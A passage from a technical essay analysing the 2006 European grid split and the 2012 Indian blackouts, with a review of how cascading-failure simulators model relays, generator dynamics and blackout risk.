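The south-eastern area needed no disconnection of customers. In the western area, pumps at storage plants and blocks of customers disconnected automatically as the frequency fell, as the defence plans required. But small generators disconnected too, because most wind turbines and small combined heat and power plants only had to withstand a fall to 49.5 Hz, while large power stations had to stay connected down to 47.5 Hz. The western area lost about 10,900 MW of generation in this way, more than it had lost in the split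 itself. Automatic systems and operators therefore had to disconnect about 17,000 MW of customers, nearly twice the original shortfall. About 5 million of the people affected were in France, according to CRE.

In the north-eastern area, the same behaviour helped at first. About 6,200 MW of wind power disconnected because the frequency was too high, and this lowered the frequency to about 50.3 Hz. Within minutes the turbines began to reconnect automatically. The transmission operators could not stop them, and the frequency rose again. Polish and Czech power stations reduced their output to compensate, so wind power from northern Germany flowed east and overloaded lines there, one of them to 140 percent of its limit. According to UCTE, there was a real danger at 10:35 p.m. that the area would split again.

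Operators in the western area started 16,800 MW of generation, mainly hydroelectric, and brought the frequency close to 50 Hz by 10:25 p.m. Reconnecting the areas was harder, because two grids can join only when their frequencies and phase angles nearly match. Several attempts failed, most of them at frequency differences of about 0.3 Hz. At 10:47 p.m. the connection over the Bechterdissen-Elsen line held, with a frequency difference of 0.18 Hz and a phase angle of less than 10 degrees. The south-eastern area rejoined two minutes later.

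The whole grid was back to normal in less than two hours, largely because all three areas had stayed live. Nobody had to restart a dead grid, as operators did in North America in 2003. UCTE also credits operators for acting on their own, because it thinks that waiting for central coordination could have given the north-eastern area time to break up further. However, some local distribution companies, also acting on their own, reconnected customers while the frequency was still low, which slowed the recovery.

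### What an ordinary check would have found

UCTE's *Interim Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* describes how investigators later ran the check that E.ON Netz had skipped. They took a record of the grid at 9:30 p.m., removed the two Conneforde-Diele circuits and simulated single outages. The loss of either Bechterdissen-Elsen or Elsen-Twistetal pushed the current on Landesbergen-Wehrendorf above 2,100 A, so RWE's relay would have tripped the line immediately. The grid at 10 p.m. failed the check for the same reasons. Ordinary N-1 screening with the right relay setting would therefore have shown the danger for half an hour.

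Without that setting, the result is less clear. E.ON Netz's own limits allowed a current a little above 2,100 A for up to an hour, so its screen might not have flagged it. But the simulations also showed that, on a group of double-circuit lines farther south, losing one circuit would in some cases have loaded the other more than 25 percent above its alarm level, which was more than E.ON Netz's rules allowed. The grid would therefore have failed a check using the company's own data, though the check might have directed attention to the wrong lines.

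RWE had the correct relay setting. It simulated the loss of the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line and found that this would not cause a cascade within its grid or on its lines to its neighbours. But it did not simulate outages inside E.ON Netz's grid, where both of the dangerous lines were. No rule at the time defined how much of a neighbour's grid an operator had to include in its simulations, a gap that later European rules addressed.

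Screening practice varied widely across Europe. According to an ERGEG survey made before 2006, Austria ran its contingency analysis every 2 minutes, Belgium every 15 minutes, and the Czech Republic when necessary. E.ON Netz had no automatic contingency analysis in its control centre and did not run the analysis at regular intervals.

Planned construction at the Borken substation also contributed. It prevented E.ON Netz from coupling two busbars there as usual, which blocked a route for power from east to west. In the simulation, coupling them reduced the current on Landesbergen-Wehrendorf by 221 A and removed the overload that losing either of the other two lines would have caused. A study done in October with standard planning data was therefore a poor guide to the grid's security that evening.

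### Why a larger search was the wrong tool

A search that started from the grid before the disconnection would have had to consider three simultaneous outages to find the problem: both Conneforde-Diele circuits and either Bechterdissen-Elsen or Elsen-Twistetal. An N-2 search would have missed this combination unless it treated the two circuits on one tower as a single contingency. In ERGEG's survey, three of 16 countries always included the loss of a double-circuit line in their analysis, and seven did so under certain conditions.

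An N-3 search could have found this set of three outages if it had covered both companies' grids and included RWE's relay setting. But a planner would probably have dismissed the set as too improbable, like the loss of the three lines in Ohio. E.ON Netz had scheduled two of the three outages, so with those two in the base case, only single outages remained to be checked.

Lists of contingencies leave out deliberate switching because a contingency is by definition an unplanned loss. This omission need not matter for planned switching, because the operator knows what will change and when, and can simulate the new configuration and then each single outage from there. ERGEG recommended a formal procedure for such calculations before and after an operator opens a line. The 14 earlier disconnections could not replace these calculations, because each had taken place with different flows and different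 lines out for maintenance.

An N-k search would not have included the busbar coupling at any value of k, because it only removes components and the coupling added a connection. The search could be widened to cover switching, but every circuit breaker that an operator might open or close would add to the number of combinations. Simulating only the action under consideration is far easier. The simulation would have shown that the coupling raised the current, but E.ON Netz had only about three minutes to set it up and act on the result. UCTE therefore recommended that operators prepare remedies in advance and regularly check by simulation that they work.

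An ordinary screening model, which calculates only steady-state power flows, could also have reproduced the start of the cascade. The investigators used such a model with the grid data from 10 p.m. to reproduce the line trips up to 10:10:25 p.m. Simulating the last few seconds before the split required a model of how generators move relative to one another. Neither an overload model nor a search over outages would have predicted that small generators would disconnect and reconnect on their own. A planner using these methods would therefore have underestimated the number of customers affected, but the first few trips were enough to show that the line over the Ems should stay in service.

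### A cheap remedy and enough time

The best time to act was before 9:38 p.m., when E.ON Netz could still have kept the line in service and made the ship wait. This would not have cut off any customers, unlike the remedy in Ohio in 2003.

After the disconnection, E.ON Netz could still have changed the output of power stations around Landesbergen, as it had done several times in similar situations, including once during an earlier disconnection of the same line. Such a change took at least 15 minutes, and 26 minutes passed between RWE's first call and when both companies agreed that they had to act. ERGEG adds that there was enough time to reconnect the line over the Ems, although E.ON Netz had cleared the ship to pass at 9:42 p.m.

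German operators had to consider remedies in a set order, which may have encouraged delay. Under the law and E.ON Netz's procedures, dispatchers had to try measures that cost nothing, such as switching, before those that cost money, such as changing generation. By the time they saw an emergency, only switching was fast enough.

### The operators' reading and the regulators' reading

UCTE and ERGEG agree on two main causes: the grid did not meet the N-1 criterion after the disconnection, and the operators coordinated badly. ERGEG adds the behaviour of small generators as a third main cause, while UCTE lists it among the factors that made the disturbance worse. Neither body audited the data the operators supplied.

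UCTE and ERGEG disagreed about the rules. UCTE found no fundamental deficiencies in them and proposed clarifications and additions. It also took the fast recovery as evidence that decentralised responsibility worked. ERGEG objected that the rules were voluntary and imprecise, and wanted legally binding ones supervised by regulators. It noted that regulators had raised the same issues after the Italian blackout of September 2003, and suggested studying a somewhat more centralised system. Both bodies had an interest in their conclusions, since UCTE was the operators' own association and ERGEG was asking for more power for regulators.

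E.ON Netz's actions fit either reading. According to UCTE, the company's own rules required dispatchers to check the N-1 criterion before opening the line, which suggests that the rules were adequate and E.ON Netz broke them. CRE accepts E.ON Netz's statement that the dispatchers followed its internal rules, and blames the rules instead. Both accounts can be true if E.ON Netz counted a guess based on experience as a check. RWE's actions favour the regulators' reading, because RWE ran the calculation that the common rules required and still missed a danger across its border.

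## The Indian blackouts of 30 and 31 July 2012

Dozens of large lines were already out of service when the grid of northern India collapsed at 2:33 a.m. on 30 July 2012, whereas operators had taken two circuits out of service shortly before the European grid split in 2006. The Indian collapse cut off supply to about 36,000 MW of demand, and operators needed until 4 p.m. to restore the region. At 1 p.m. the next day, a line that had tripped on 30 July tripped again, and the northern, eastern and north-eastern regions collapsed, with about 48,000 MW of demand. *Lessons Learned from July 2012 Indian Blackout*, by Lai, Zhang and colleagues, cites press reports that put the number of people affected at 620 million.

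Two official accounts appeared in August. POSOCO, the company that ran the national and regional control centres, published its *Report on the Grid Disturbances on 30th July and 31st July 2012* (2012) a week after the blackouts. The Enquiry Committee (2012), which the Ministry of Power had set up, reported on 16 August. The heads of POSOCO and of Powergrid, the owner of the line that tripped, were at first members of the Committee. After the second blackout the ministry replaced them with a retired regulator and an engineering professor, but the two heads continued to assist the inquiry, so neither account is fully independent.

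### A surplus in the west and a shortage in the north

Four of India's five regional grids were synchronized, and the fifth, the southern grid, was connected to them only by direct-current links. The monsoon had failed in the north, raising demand for irrigation and cooling, while rain in the west had lowered demand there. At 2:30 a.m. on 30 July, the northern grid was importing about 5,760 MW, some 2,000 MW more than scheduled.

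The extra power reached the northern region through the eastern region, while the direct flow from west to north was slightly below schedule. The eastern region was scheduled to send 278 MW to the western region but instead received 2,654 MW from it. The eastern region sent 3,123 MW to the northern region, compared with a scheduled 1,192 MW.

The pricing rules encouraged states to draw more power than scheduled. States and power stations could depart from their schedules if they paid a charge that depended on the grid's frequency, and near 50 Hz the charge was nominal. The frequency that night was 49.68 Hz, within the permitted range, so a state could take extra power cheaply. But frequency is the same everywhere in a synchronised grid, so a charge based on it cannot discourage the use of one particular overloaded route.

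### Forty-eight lines out of service

The Enquiry Committee printed a list of the large lines that were out before each collapse. Both lists have 48 entries.

| Reason for the outage | 30 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Opened to control high voltage | 29 | 28 |
| Planned work or construction | 9 | 8 |
| Forced outage | 7 | 9 |
| Tripped on high voltage | 2 | 2 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 |

Operators had opened more than half of these lines on purpose. A long line that carries little power produces reactive power and raises the voltage around it, and India had too little equipment to absorb the surplus. Opening a lightly loaded line was therefore a sensible local remedy, but it removed a path the grid might need later. Voltages also differed from place to place. At 2 a.m. the substation at Bhusawal, in the western region, was at 439 kilovolts against a nominal 400, while Gwalior, near the boundary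 with the north, was at 388.

Near that boundary, the most important route ran from Bina through Gwalior to Agra. It had two circuits, and Powergrid had taken one out of service on 27 and 28 July to upgrade it to a higher voltage. *Grid Management* (2014), by India's national auditor (CAG), notes that Powergrid had asked for three days and was allowed two, until 6 p.m. on 29 July. The auditor thought an extension was very likely from the start. The circuit returned to service on 7 August.

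The remaining circuit nearly failed on the afternoon of 29 July. Firstpost's *Northern Grid almost failed a day before collapse* (2012) quotes POSOCO's initial findings, which describe a "near miss situation" at 3:10 p.m., with heavy flow on the single circuit. CAG also records the near miss. The boundary weakened over the next eleven hours.

| Time | Line lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3:15 p.m. | Badod-Kota | Protection tripped it, then a breaker problem kept it out |
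| 9:45 p.m. | Bhinmal-Kankroli | Broken insulator |
| 10:18 p.m. | Zerda-Kankroli | Crew needed to retrieve a stuck tool |
| 12:10 a.m. | Badod-Modak | Overload |
| 1:35 a.m. | 220-kilovolt line at Gwalior | Overload |

By then four of the eight alternating-current lines between the western and northern regions were out. The line at Gwalior lay inside the western region, but it had been bringing about 270 MW to the substation that fed Agra. When it tripped, the 400-kilovolt line from Bina had to carry that power.

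### Instructions that changed little

Control room operators saw the risk before the first blackout. At 9:10 p.m. on 29 July the northern centre told six states that the Gwalior-Agra line was carrying 896 MW with its other circuit out, and that the states would be responsible if the line tripped. At 10:48 p.m. the western centre reported low voltage at Gwalior and a large phase angle between the western and northern grids. The flow to Agra rose to 975 MW by 11:30 p.m. and passed 1,050 MW by 1:21 a.m.

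Just before the collapse, Uttar Pradesh was still taking 861 MW more than its schedule, Haryana 518 MW and Punjab 325 MW. In the west, the Sipat power station was producing about 400 MW too much. Its managers refused to reduce output because a new unit was on trial and due to enter commercial operation on 1 August.

State control rooms recorded load cuts in their logs, but the Enquiry Committee found hardly any effect on the line. Disobedience only partly explains this. In a grid with many paths, a cut in demand reduces the flow a little on each of them. POSOCO estimated that lowering the flow on the Badod-Kota line by 10 MW would require disconnecting at least 100 MW of demand in the north and cutting generation in the west by a similar amount.

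The control centres also had weak sanctions. The Committee called the maximum legal penalty meagre compared with the damage that disobedience could cause, and reported that some penalties had never been paid. POSOCO's national centre could have imposed a congestion charge, but believed that the rules forbade this when forced outages had caused the congestion. That ban was in a detailed procedure that the national centre had written and the regulator had approved. The Committee found no such ban in the regulation itself.

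### A trip without a fault

At 2:33:11 a.m. a Zone 3 relay at Bina disconnected the line to Gwalior. The line was carrying about 1,450 MW at 374 kilovolts, and the relay's records show no fault. The relay had responded to heavy load at low voltage, as on the Sammis-Star line in Ohio. The line had two sets of relays, either of which could trip it, and only one operated.

Powergrid had built the line for 765 kilovolts and was running it at 400. The current was below the line's thermal limit, but the line was consuming a great deal of reactive power. Its surge impedance loading, the load at which a line consumes as much reactive power as it produces, was 691 MW. Consumption grows with the square of the current. The current was 2,230 amperes, about 2.2 times its value at 691 MW and normal voltage, so the line was consuming about five times as much reactive power as it would under those conditions.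 This lowered the voltage further and brought the relay closer to tripping.

Power for the north now had to travel from the west through the east, a very long way round.

| Seconds after the trip | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | The last alternating-current route from west to north opens near Bhinmal |
| 2 | Two circuits between Rourkela and Jamshedpur, in the east, trip on Zone 3 |
| 3.5 to 3.7 | The main lines from east to north trip |
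| 10 | Frequency in the north is below 47.5 Hz, where generators disconnect |

The collapse was fast because this route was long. A longer route has a higher reactance, so the phase angle between its ends must be wider to carry the same power. Power depends on the sine of that angle and peaks at 90 degrees. Beyond that, a wider angle delivers less power, so the northern generators slow down further, the angle widens again, and the two groups of generators lose synchronism. As in Europe in 2006, voltage collapsed along the boundary between the groups and relays there tripped. On the lines from Patna to Balia, between east and north, the voltage from wire to earth fell to about 37 kilovolts, from a normal 231.

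Six of the circuits between east and north had high-capacity conductors, and two of those had extra equipment to help them carry power over long distances, but thermal capacity no longer mattered once synchronism was lost.

### Ten thousand megawatts of protection on paper

The north should have survived being cut off from its neighbours. It had agreed to install relays that would disconnect about 4,000 MW of customers when frequency fell below set levels, and another 6,000 MW when frequency fell too fast. The Enquiry Committee put the lost imports at about 5,800 MW. POSOCO calculated at most 4,367 MW, because direct-current links were still delivering 1,400 MW when the north separated. On either figure, about half of the agreed load shedding would have covered the loss.

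The relays produced practically no relief. The immediate cause of the collapse is therefore clear, but why the relays failed is not, and POSOCO left that question for a separate examination. The Committee observed that nobody had taken violations of the security rules seriously, because everyone focused on states that drew too much power.

A governor automatically raises a generator's output when frequency falls and lowers it when frequency rises. India's grid code had required working governors for several years. Generating companies had objected that the frequency varied too widely, so regulators had narrowed the permitted band and amended the rule in 2010. The Committee still found no evidence of governor action on either day. In the regions that kept their power on 30 July, frequency rose to 50.92 Hz because generation exceeded demand, and about 3,340 MW of generation tripped.

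As a further defence, engineers had approved a special protection scheme that would disconnect customers in the north as soon as the Gwalior-Agra line was lost, but it had not yet been installed. Someone had therefore already identified the loss of this line as dangerous.

### The same line a day later

On 31 July the north was importing less, about 4,450 MW just before the collapse. But two 400-kilovolt lines at Zerda, the other main route from west to north, had tripped repeatedly overnight and were out by 8 a.m. A 250 MW generator at Suratgarh, in Rajasthan, shut down at 12:50 p.m., and Haryana's imports rose by almost 700 MW between 12:30 and 12:57 p.m. The two lines from Badod tripped on overload at 12:57 and 12:59 p.m., and at 1:00:13 p.m. the Zone 3 relay at Bina disconnected the line to Gwalior again.

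On 31 July the line was carrying 1,254 megavolt-amperes at 362 kilovolts. The formula Z = V²/S gives an apparent impedance of about 105 ohms, compared with 96 ohms the day before. If the relay had responded only to the size of the impedance, it would have tripped earlier on 30 July, at a lower load. But such relays also respond to the angle between voltage and current. The Enquiry Committee reports more reactive flow on 31 July, which made the load look more like a fault. A model that gave this relay a single trip value in megawatts could therefore have been correct on only one of the two days.

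On 30 July the grid had split along the boundary between the eastern and northern regions. On 31 July it split within the eastern region, close to the western region, so most of the east and all of the north-east stayed connected to the north and shared its shortage. POSOCO put the loss of supply to this combined area at 3,912 MW. Load-shedding relays rated to disconnect more than 11,000 MW of demand again disconnected far too little. Frequency held at 48.12 Hz for about a minute, then fell, and the three regions blacked out. POSOCO suspected that the frequency fell because another generator had tripped or demand had risen.

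Working defences helped the southern grid survive. It lost about 2,000 MW when the eastern region collapsed, but its relays disconnected about 984 MW of customer demand, and a direct-current link from the west automatically delivered 220 MW more. The southern grid's frequency fell to 48.88 Hz.

### From one outage to several dozen

The Committee concluded that the grid could not have stayed stable after losing the Bina-Gwalior line on either day. Given the actual state of the grid, the trigger each day was therefore a single outage, and even a search limited to single outages would have included it.

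A search from the intact grid would have had almost no chance of finding this combination of outages. Most of the 48 missing lines were far from the boundary, and the Committee singled out only a few as having weakened it. Even if only nine outages mattered, including Bina-Gwalior, and a planner had already narrowed the search to 100 lines, there would be 1.9 trillion sets of nine to test, which would take 60 years at one millisecond each. If all 48 outages and Bina-Gwalior mattered, a grid with an assumed 500 large lines would have about 10^68 sets of 49. The Random Chemistry method reduces each random set to at most five outages, so it could not have returned a set of nine.

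Even a planner who tested the right set of line outages might have missed the blackout. Starting from the scheduled flows, the planner would have assumed that power was going from east to west, but almost ten times as much was actually going from west to east. The direct flow from west to north was close to schedule, but the detour through the east carried far more power than the planner would have assumed.

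POSOCO described the events of 31 July as an "N-G-3 contingency", the loss of a generator and three lines, and pointed out that nobody plans or operates the grid for such a loss. This description makes the event sound more unusual than it was, because the lines did not fail independently. The two at Badod tripped because they were overloaded, the relay on the Bina-Gwalior line tripped because of heavy load and low voltage, and the smaller lines beside that line tripped about two seconds later. In an N-k search, most of these trips would belong to the cascade, not the trigger set.

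POSOCO made a better argument in a letter of July 2011, in which it advised planners to require that the grid survive a second outage after operators had adjusted to the first. That rule would have given more margin, but it depends on operators being able to adjust the grid between outages. In July 2012, operators lacked the means to make states and power stations comply.

### What the control rooms could see

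Operators could not use the real state of the grid as a base case because they did not know it. The national and western control centres were watching a frozen reading of 1,000 MW on the Bina-Gwalior line, while the true flow was almost 50 percent higher. Before the first collapse, the northern control centre was receiving no up-to-date data from 21 percent of its stations, and the eastern centre none from 38 percent. The regional centres did not normally monitor most 220-kilovolt lines, which carry little power when the larger lines are in service. With those larger lines out, trips on the 220-kilovolt network helped to push the Bina-Gwalior line to its limit.

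The official accounts differ on whether screening was possible. The Enquiry Committee wrote that operators could use online contingency analysis to determine whether the grid was secure, though it also called the state estimator slow and unreliable. POSOCO wrote that it could not run the state estimator or the contingency program because data were missing. POSOCO had an interest in blaming the data, since other companies had to supply them, but its account fits the frozen reading and the missing stations better.

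Even the lists of outages made afterwards contain errors. The Committee's list for 30 July omits the Badod-Modak line and a circuit from Sipat to Ranchi, which POSOCO's tables show as out. Its list for 31 July includes Badod-Kota, although that line was carrying 290 MW three minutes before the collapse. Investigators did not produce a correct list in two weeks, so an operator at night would have struggled to do so in minutes.

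The national centre published limits on how much power could safely flow between regions, which provided a rougher check, but it revised them only for planned outages. It told the Committee that the calculation needed specialists and that operators could not do it in real time. CAG later applied the centre's method and found that the outages of Badod-Kota and Zerda-Kankroli would have lowered the available transfer capability from west to north to 1,600 MW, while about 2,040 MW was flowing just before the first collapse. CAG also faulted the operators for doing too little offline simulation.

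### Could a model have shown the loss of synchronism?

Ordinary screening against line ratings would have found nothing wrong with the Bina-Gwalior line, since its current was within the thermal limit. A program would have needed the relay's settings and the voltage to predict the first trip. It would also have had to calculate the motion of the generators to predict what followed, and India's control centres had no tool for that.

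The Enquiry Committee modelled a simplified system rather than the real grid, with two generators joined by a short line carrying 800 MW and a long one carrying 400 MW. When it removed the short line, the generators fell out of phase in about 2.3 seconds. This shows that losing a short connection can separate two areas, but not that the Indian grid had to separate in July 2012. The Committee wrote that specific answers would require a detailed simulation of all four regions.

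Lai and colleagues modelled the 31 July blackout. They represented each region by one block of hydroelectric generation, one of thermal generation and one load, and treated the north-east as part of the east. When they removed the Agra-Gwalior line after 60 seconds and the other connections between west and north half a second later, the north lost synchronism. They then raised the north's hydroelectric output in steps of 5 percent, or 500 MW. The north still lost synchronism with 1,000 MW extra, but stayed in synchronism with 1,500 MW extra.

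That result suggests that the operators had been asking for roughly the right thing. On 31 July the north was importing about 2,500 MW more than scheduled, so a return to schedule would have reduced its imports by more than was needed in the model. However, the model is too crude to be strong evidence. Its generators had the software's default controls, and it contained no relays, so the researchers had to remove the lines by hand.

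The companion paper, *Investigation on July 2012 Indian Blackout*, covers 30 July and gives less support. It tested how far demand in the north could rise before generators there lost synchronism. Without automatic voltage regulators, the limit was 3.5 percent, or about 1,300 MW. With regulators, the generators stayed synchronized even after demand rose 5 percent. Since the outcome depended on a control that most real generators have, the paper mainly shows how sensitive such models are to their assumptions. It did not replay the line trips either.

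Neither reconstruction therefore shows whether a realistic simulation on the evening of 29 July would have predicted the collapse. But operators could tell that the Bina-Gwalior line was critical without predicting which regions would lose power, because the approved protection scheme, the near miss and their own messages all indicated it.

### Why a known danger came back

Operators had more than five hours between the first warning to the states and the collapse of 30 July, far longer than operators had in Ohio or Germany. They then had 21 hours between the full restoration of the north and the second collapse. Most of what had made the grid fragile was unchanged. One circuit through Gwalior was still out, the special protection scheme was not installed, and the relay at Bina had the same setting. Sipat was producing 429 MW above schedule, and its managers again refused to cut output.

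POSOCO lists earlier blackouts from similar relay trips on stressed lines in the northern grid in October 2007 and twice on 2 January 2010, and in Mumbai in November 2010. The Bina-Gwalior line itself had not tripped this way before 30 July, which may explain why nobody had checked its relay setting, but does not explain the second blackout on 31 July. Collecting and matching the relay records took time, but setting a lower limit on the line's flow would have required no knowledge of the relay.

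To enforce such a limit, states that were short of power would have had to disconnect customers, and the control centres could only ask them to do it. POSOCO's table of messages for 31 July lists none between 8:37 a.m. and 12:42 p.m. At 12:45 p.m. the northern centre warned Haryana of a grid incident if it did not reduce its imports. The western centre's last message, which called for urgent action to save the grid, is timed at 1 p.m., the same minute the line tripped.

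Soon after the second collapse, engineers changed the relay setting and put the protection scheme into service, and the national centre began to base its transfer limits on surge impedance loading. This gave the Bina-Gwalior line a limit of 691 MW, less than half of what it had carried on 30 July. The new relay setting made a false trip less likely, but only the lower flows and the protection scheme addressed the consequences of losing the line to other causes, such as lightning or a tree.

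## Cascade simulators that include relays and chance

A program that compares flows with line ratings would have missed the relay trips at Bina, however many outages it combined. Some researchers have therefore changed the model instead of enlarging the search. Their simulators add relays that may trip wrongly, generators that can fall out of step, or years of growth and repair. Many draw outages at random to estimate how often blackouts of each size occur, instead of looking for the worst case.

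### Relays that trip by chance

In *Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances* (2005), Chen, Thorp and Dobson simulated the hidden relay failures that Thorp and others had studied in the 1990s. In their model, a line that trips exposes every line that shares an end with it, and an exposed line may then trip even though nothing is wrong with it.

1. The program picks a line at random, trips it and recomputes the flows with the linear DC power flow.

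2. If a line is now above its limit, the program trips it and recomputes the flows again.

3. If no line is above its limit, the program finds the lines exposed by the last trip and draws at random whether one of them trips wrongly. The standard chance is 1 in 100 for a line within its limit. A line that survives its first exposure cannot trip wrongly later in the run.

4. If the grid splits, the program follows each island separately. After every third trip, and after every split, it adjusts generation and disconnects the least demand that brings all flows within their limits.

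5. When nothing more trips, the program records the demand lost, the sequence of outages and the probability of that sequence.

At 1 in 100, a run with four wrong trips would hardly ever occur. The program therefore raises the chance and corrects for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Raising the chance to 1 in 10 makes four wrong trips in a row 10,000 times as likely, so the program gives each such run a weight of 1/10,000. The exposed lines that did not trip need a similar correction.

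On a test grid with 118 buses, the expected loss began to rise sharply once lines carried an average of 79 percent of their limits. Near that level, blackout sizes had a heavy tail, meaning very large blackouts were much more common than they would be if frequency fell exponentially with size. On a 179-bus model of the western North American grid, fewer hidden failures made large blackouts rarer, but the heavy tail remained. Adjusting the grid after every trip instead of after every fourth reduced the expected loss by almost 60 percent.

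The figure of 1 in 100 has weak support. Chen and colleagues chose it partly because it gave a tail like the one in North American blackout records. They also made a rough calculation, based on the four or five hidden failures in a typical major disturbance and the western grid's record of about 150 disturbances in 16 years. If a cascade could start in any cycle of the current, 60 times a second, the chance of five wrong trips in any one cycle is about 5 in a billion, which makes the chance of each about 1 in 50. But a cascade needs a first fault. If only 1,000 line trips a year (an invented figure) could have started one, the same calculation gives almost 40 percent per exposed line.

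The model would also have been a poor guide to the Indian blackouts. In the model, the chance of a wrong trip rises with the flow only above the line's limit, so the Bina-Gwalior line would have had a 1 in 100 chance of tripping when exposed, but heavy load and low voltage made the trip close to certain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model omits voltage and that their results are qualitative.

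### A grid that grows towards its limits

The OPA model adds a slow cycle of growth and repair to a similar simulation of cascades. *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems* (Carreras, Lynch and colleagues, 2004) describes a version in which demand grows, engineers respond to failures and generating capacity increases.

*Resilience and performance of the power grid* (2020), a later application to the Balearic Islands, gives typical settings. Demand rises by 0.005 percent a day, or about 2 percent a year, with some random variation. Each day, any line may fail by chance. If one does, the program adjusts generation to the remaining lines, and any line still overloaded may fail too. This repeats until no more lines fail. In the standard model, engineers then upgrade the lines involved in a blackout.

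Growing demand brings the simulated grid closer to its limits and upgrades add capacity, so the grid settles near the loading at which large blackouts become common. An upgrade that prevents a blackout today can have less effect over decades because demand grows into the new capacity. A search on a single day's base case cannot show this long-term effect.

*Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* uses 19 years of North American data to question the theory behind OPA, that grids organise themselves towards a critical point. The records contain only 435 blackouts in the first 15 years, some without a size, so they can hardly settle the question. The simulation by Chen and colleagues also produced a heavy tail without any growth or repair, although only near one level of loading. OPA's theory would explain why a real grid stays near that level, but a heavy tail alone does not prove the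 theory.

### Following the generators and the relay timers

Both of these models calculate only a series of steady states, so they cannot show generators losing synchronism. Dynamic simulators calculate how each generator speeds up or slows down, and they start a timer whenever a measurement crosses a relay's threshold.

*Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) describes a cascade simulator called COSMIC, which models voltage and five types of relay. Three types protect lines, responding to current, temperature or apparent impedance, and two disconnect customers when voltage or frequency is low. In one run on a 39-bus grid, nothing tripped for almost 52 seconds after the two initial outages. Six lines then tripped within about a second, and the grid broke into three islands.

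COSMIC models only the short-reaching Zone 1 setting of impedance relays. It therefore leaves out the Zone 3 relays that tripped lines in Ohio and India, although it calculates the voltages and currents that such relays measure.

A detailed model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the grid. Song and colleagues simulated 1,200 random double outages on a model of the Polish grid. In 1,081 cases nothing further happened, and in 88 at least one more event followed. In the other 31, the solver found no solution, and the program counted the whole grid as blacked out. If those 31 blackouts were real, they would imply that more than 100,000 pairs could black out all of Poland, whereas Eppstein and Hines found 336 dangerous pairs with a linear simulator. Song and colleagues warn that their model may exaggerate the frequency of very large blackouts.

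*Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (Dai, Preece and Panteli, 2022) models relays that disconnect generators that have lost synchronism, but not voltage instability. Simulating 1,000 double outages on a 200-bus grid took 14.8 hours, or about 53 seconds each. A 2,000-bus grid has more than two million possible double outages. Simulating them all at the same speed would take over three years on one computer, and each simulation would probably be slower on the larger grid.

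### How far the simulators agree

Researchers compare simulators by starting both with the same outages and listing the lines that fail afterwards. The measure of agreement is

R = (lines on both lists) / (lines on either list)

averaged over all the cases. If one simulator trips lines 1 to 4 and the other trips lines 3 to 8, they share two lines out of eight, and R is 0.25.

Song and colleagues compared COSMIC with a linear simulator on the 336 dangerous Polish pairs. In *Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, Cotilla-Sanchez (2024) compared descendants of the same two programs on RTS-96, a standard test grid with 120 lines. That comparison covered all 7,140 double outages and the same number of random triple outages.

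| Comparison | Cases compared | Agreement (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Polish grid, dangerous pairs, whole cascade | 336 | 0.19 |
| Polish grid, dangerous pairs, first ten outages | 336 | 0.35 |
| RTS-96, double outages | 26 cascades | 0.56 |
| RTS-96, triple outages | 77 cascades | 0.17 |

The simulators disagree partly because their cascades differ in length. In the Polish comparison, the linear simulator tripped 26.7 lines on average and COSMIC 7.5. Even if every line COSMIC tripped had also tripped in the linear simulator, a typical case would have scored only about 0.28 for agreement. Dai and colleagues also found longer cascades with the linear simulator on their 200-bus grid. Their linear simulator trips all overloaded lines at once, while their dynamic one trips the most heavily overloaded line first, which can relieve the others.

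The simulators agreed much better on which lines matter. On RTS-96, Cotilla-Sanchez ranked lines by how often they were among the initial outages of a cascade. Because of ties, the linear simulator's top five places contained ten lines and COSMIC's contained thirteen. All ten were among the thirteen, whereas two random selections of those sizes would share about one line. This supports Eppstein and Hines's proposal to use such lists for planning upgrades and inspections. However, the two programs share code and have similar overload relays, so more independent tools might agree less. *Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies* (Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues, 2018) compared several steady-state simulators on the same grid and found common trends, but enough discrepancies that an engineer's choice of tool could affect the recommendations.

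### Checking simulators against real blackouts

A working group of the engineering society IEEE advised against requiring a simulator to reproduce a real blackout exactly. Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools*, point out that even a real grid can respond differently to similar faults on successive days, because a small difference determines whether a relay trips. Engineers reproduced the western blackout of August 1996 only after substantially changing the models of individual components, and a model adjusted to fit one blackout may still simulate the next one incorrectly.

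The working group therefore also recommends comparing statistics, such as the distribution of blackout sizes. OPA has had the most thorough test of this kind. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) reports 16,788 simulated cascades, with 28,361 line outages in all, on a 1,553-bus model of the western grid. Bialek and colleagues call OPA's match with western blackout records reasonable. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues later extended the tests to a much more detailed model in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*.

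A simulator can match blackout statistics and still direct a planner to the wrong lines. In *Evaluating the Impact of Modeling Assumptions for Cascading Failure Simulation*, Fitzmaurice, Cotilla-Sanchez and Hines (2012) compared two models based on power flow with a model that has no electrical physics, in which a line fails once enough of its neighbours have failed. The model without physics produced cascades of about the same length as the other two, but mostly different lines failed.

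### Worst case or expected loss

Worst-case search aims to identify the most damaging disturbance before it happens. *Modeling and Identification of Worst-Case Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2017) treats the initial disturbance as an input and uses optimal control theory to choose the most harmful one. Dobson and Newman (2017), in *Cascading blackout overall structure and some implications for sampling and mitigation*, instead recommend sampling from all the sources of uncertainty to estimate risk. The usual measure of risk is expected loss, the sum over all scenarios of probability times unserved demand.

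A worst-case search does not show how likely its result is. It also usually simulates each trigger only once, although chance affects what follows. In *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026), simulations that all began with an outage at the same bus of a 39-bus grid took different paths and ended with very different amounts of demand served.

Random sampling can miss every dangerous case. Eppstein and Hines found that about one pair in 12,500 was dangerous on the Polish grid, so a random sample of 1,200 pairs would have about a 9 percent chance of including any. Sampling also needs probabilities for the first outages, and FirstEnergy's records would have given misleading probabilities for the lines near Cleveland.

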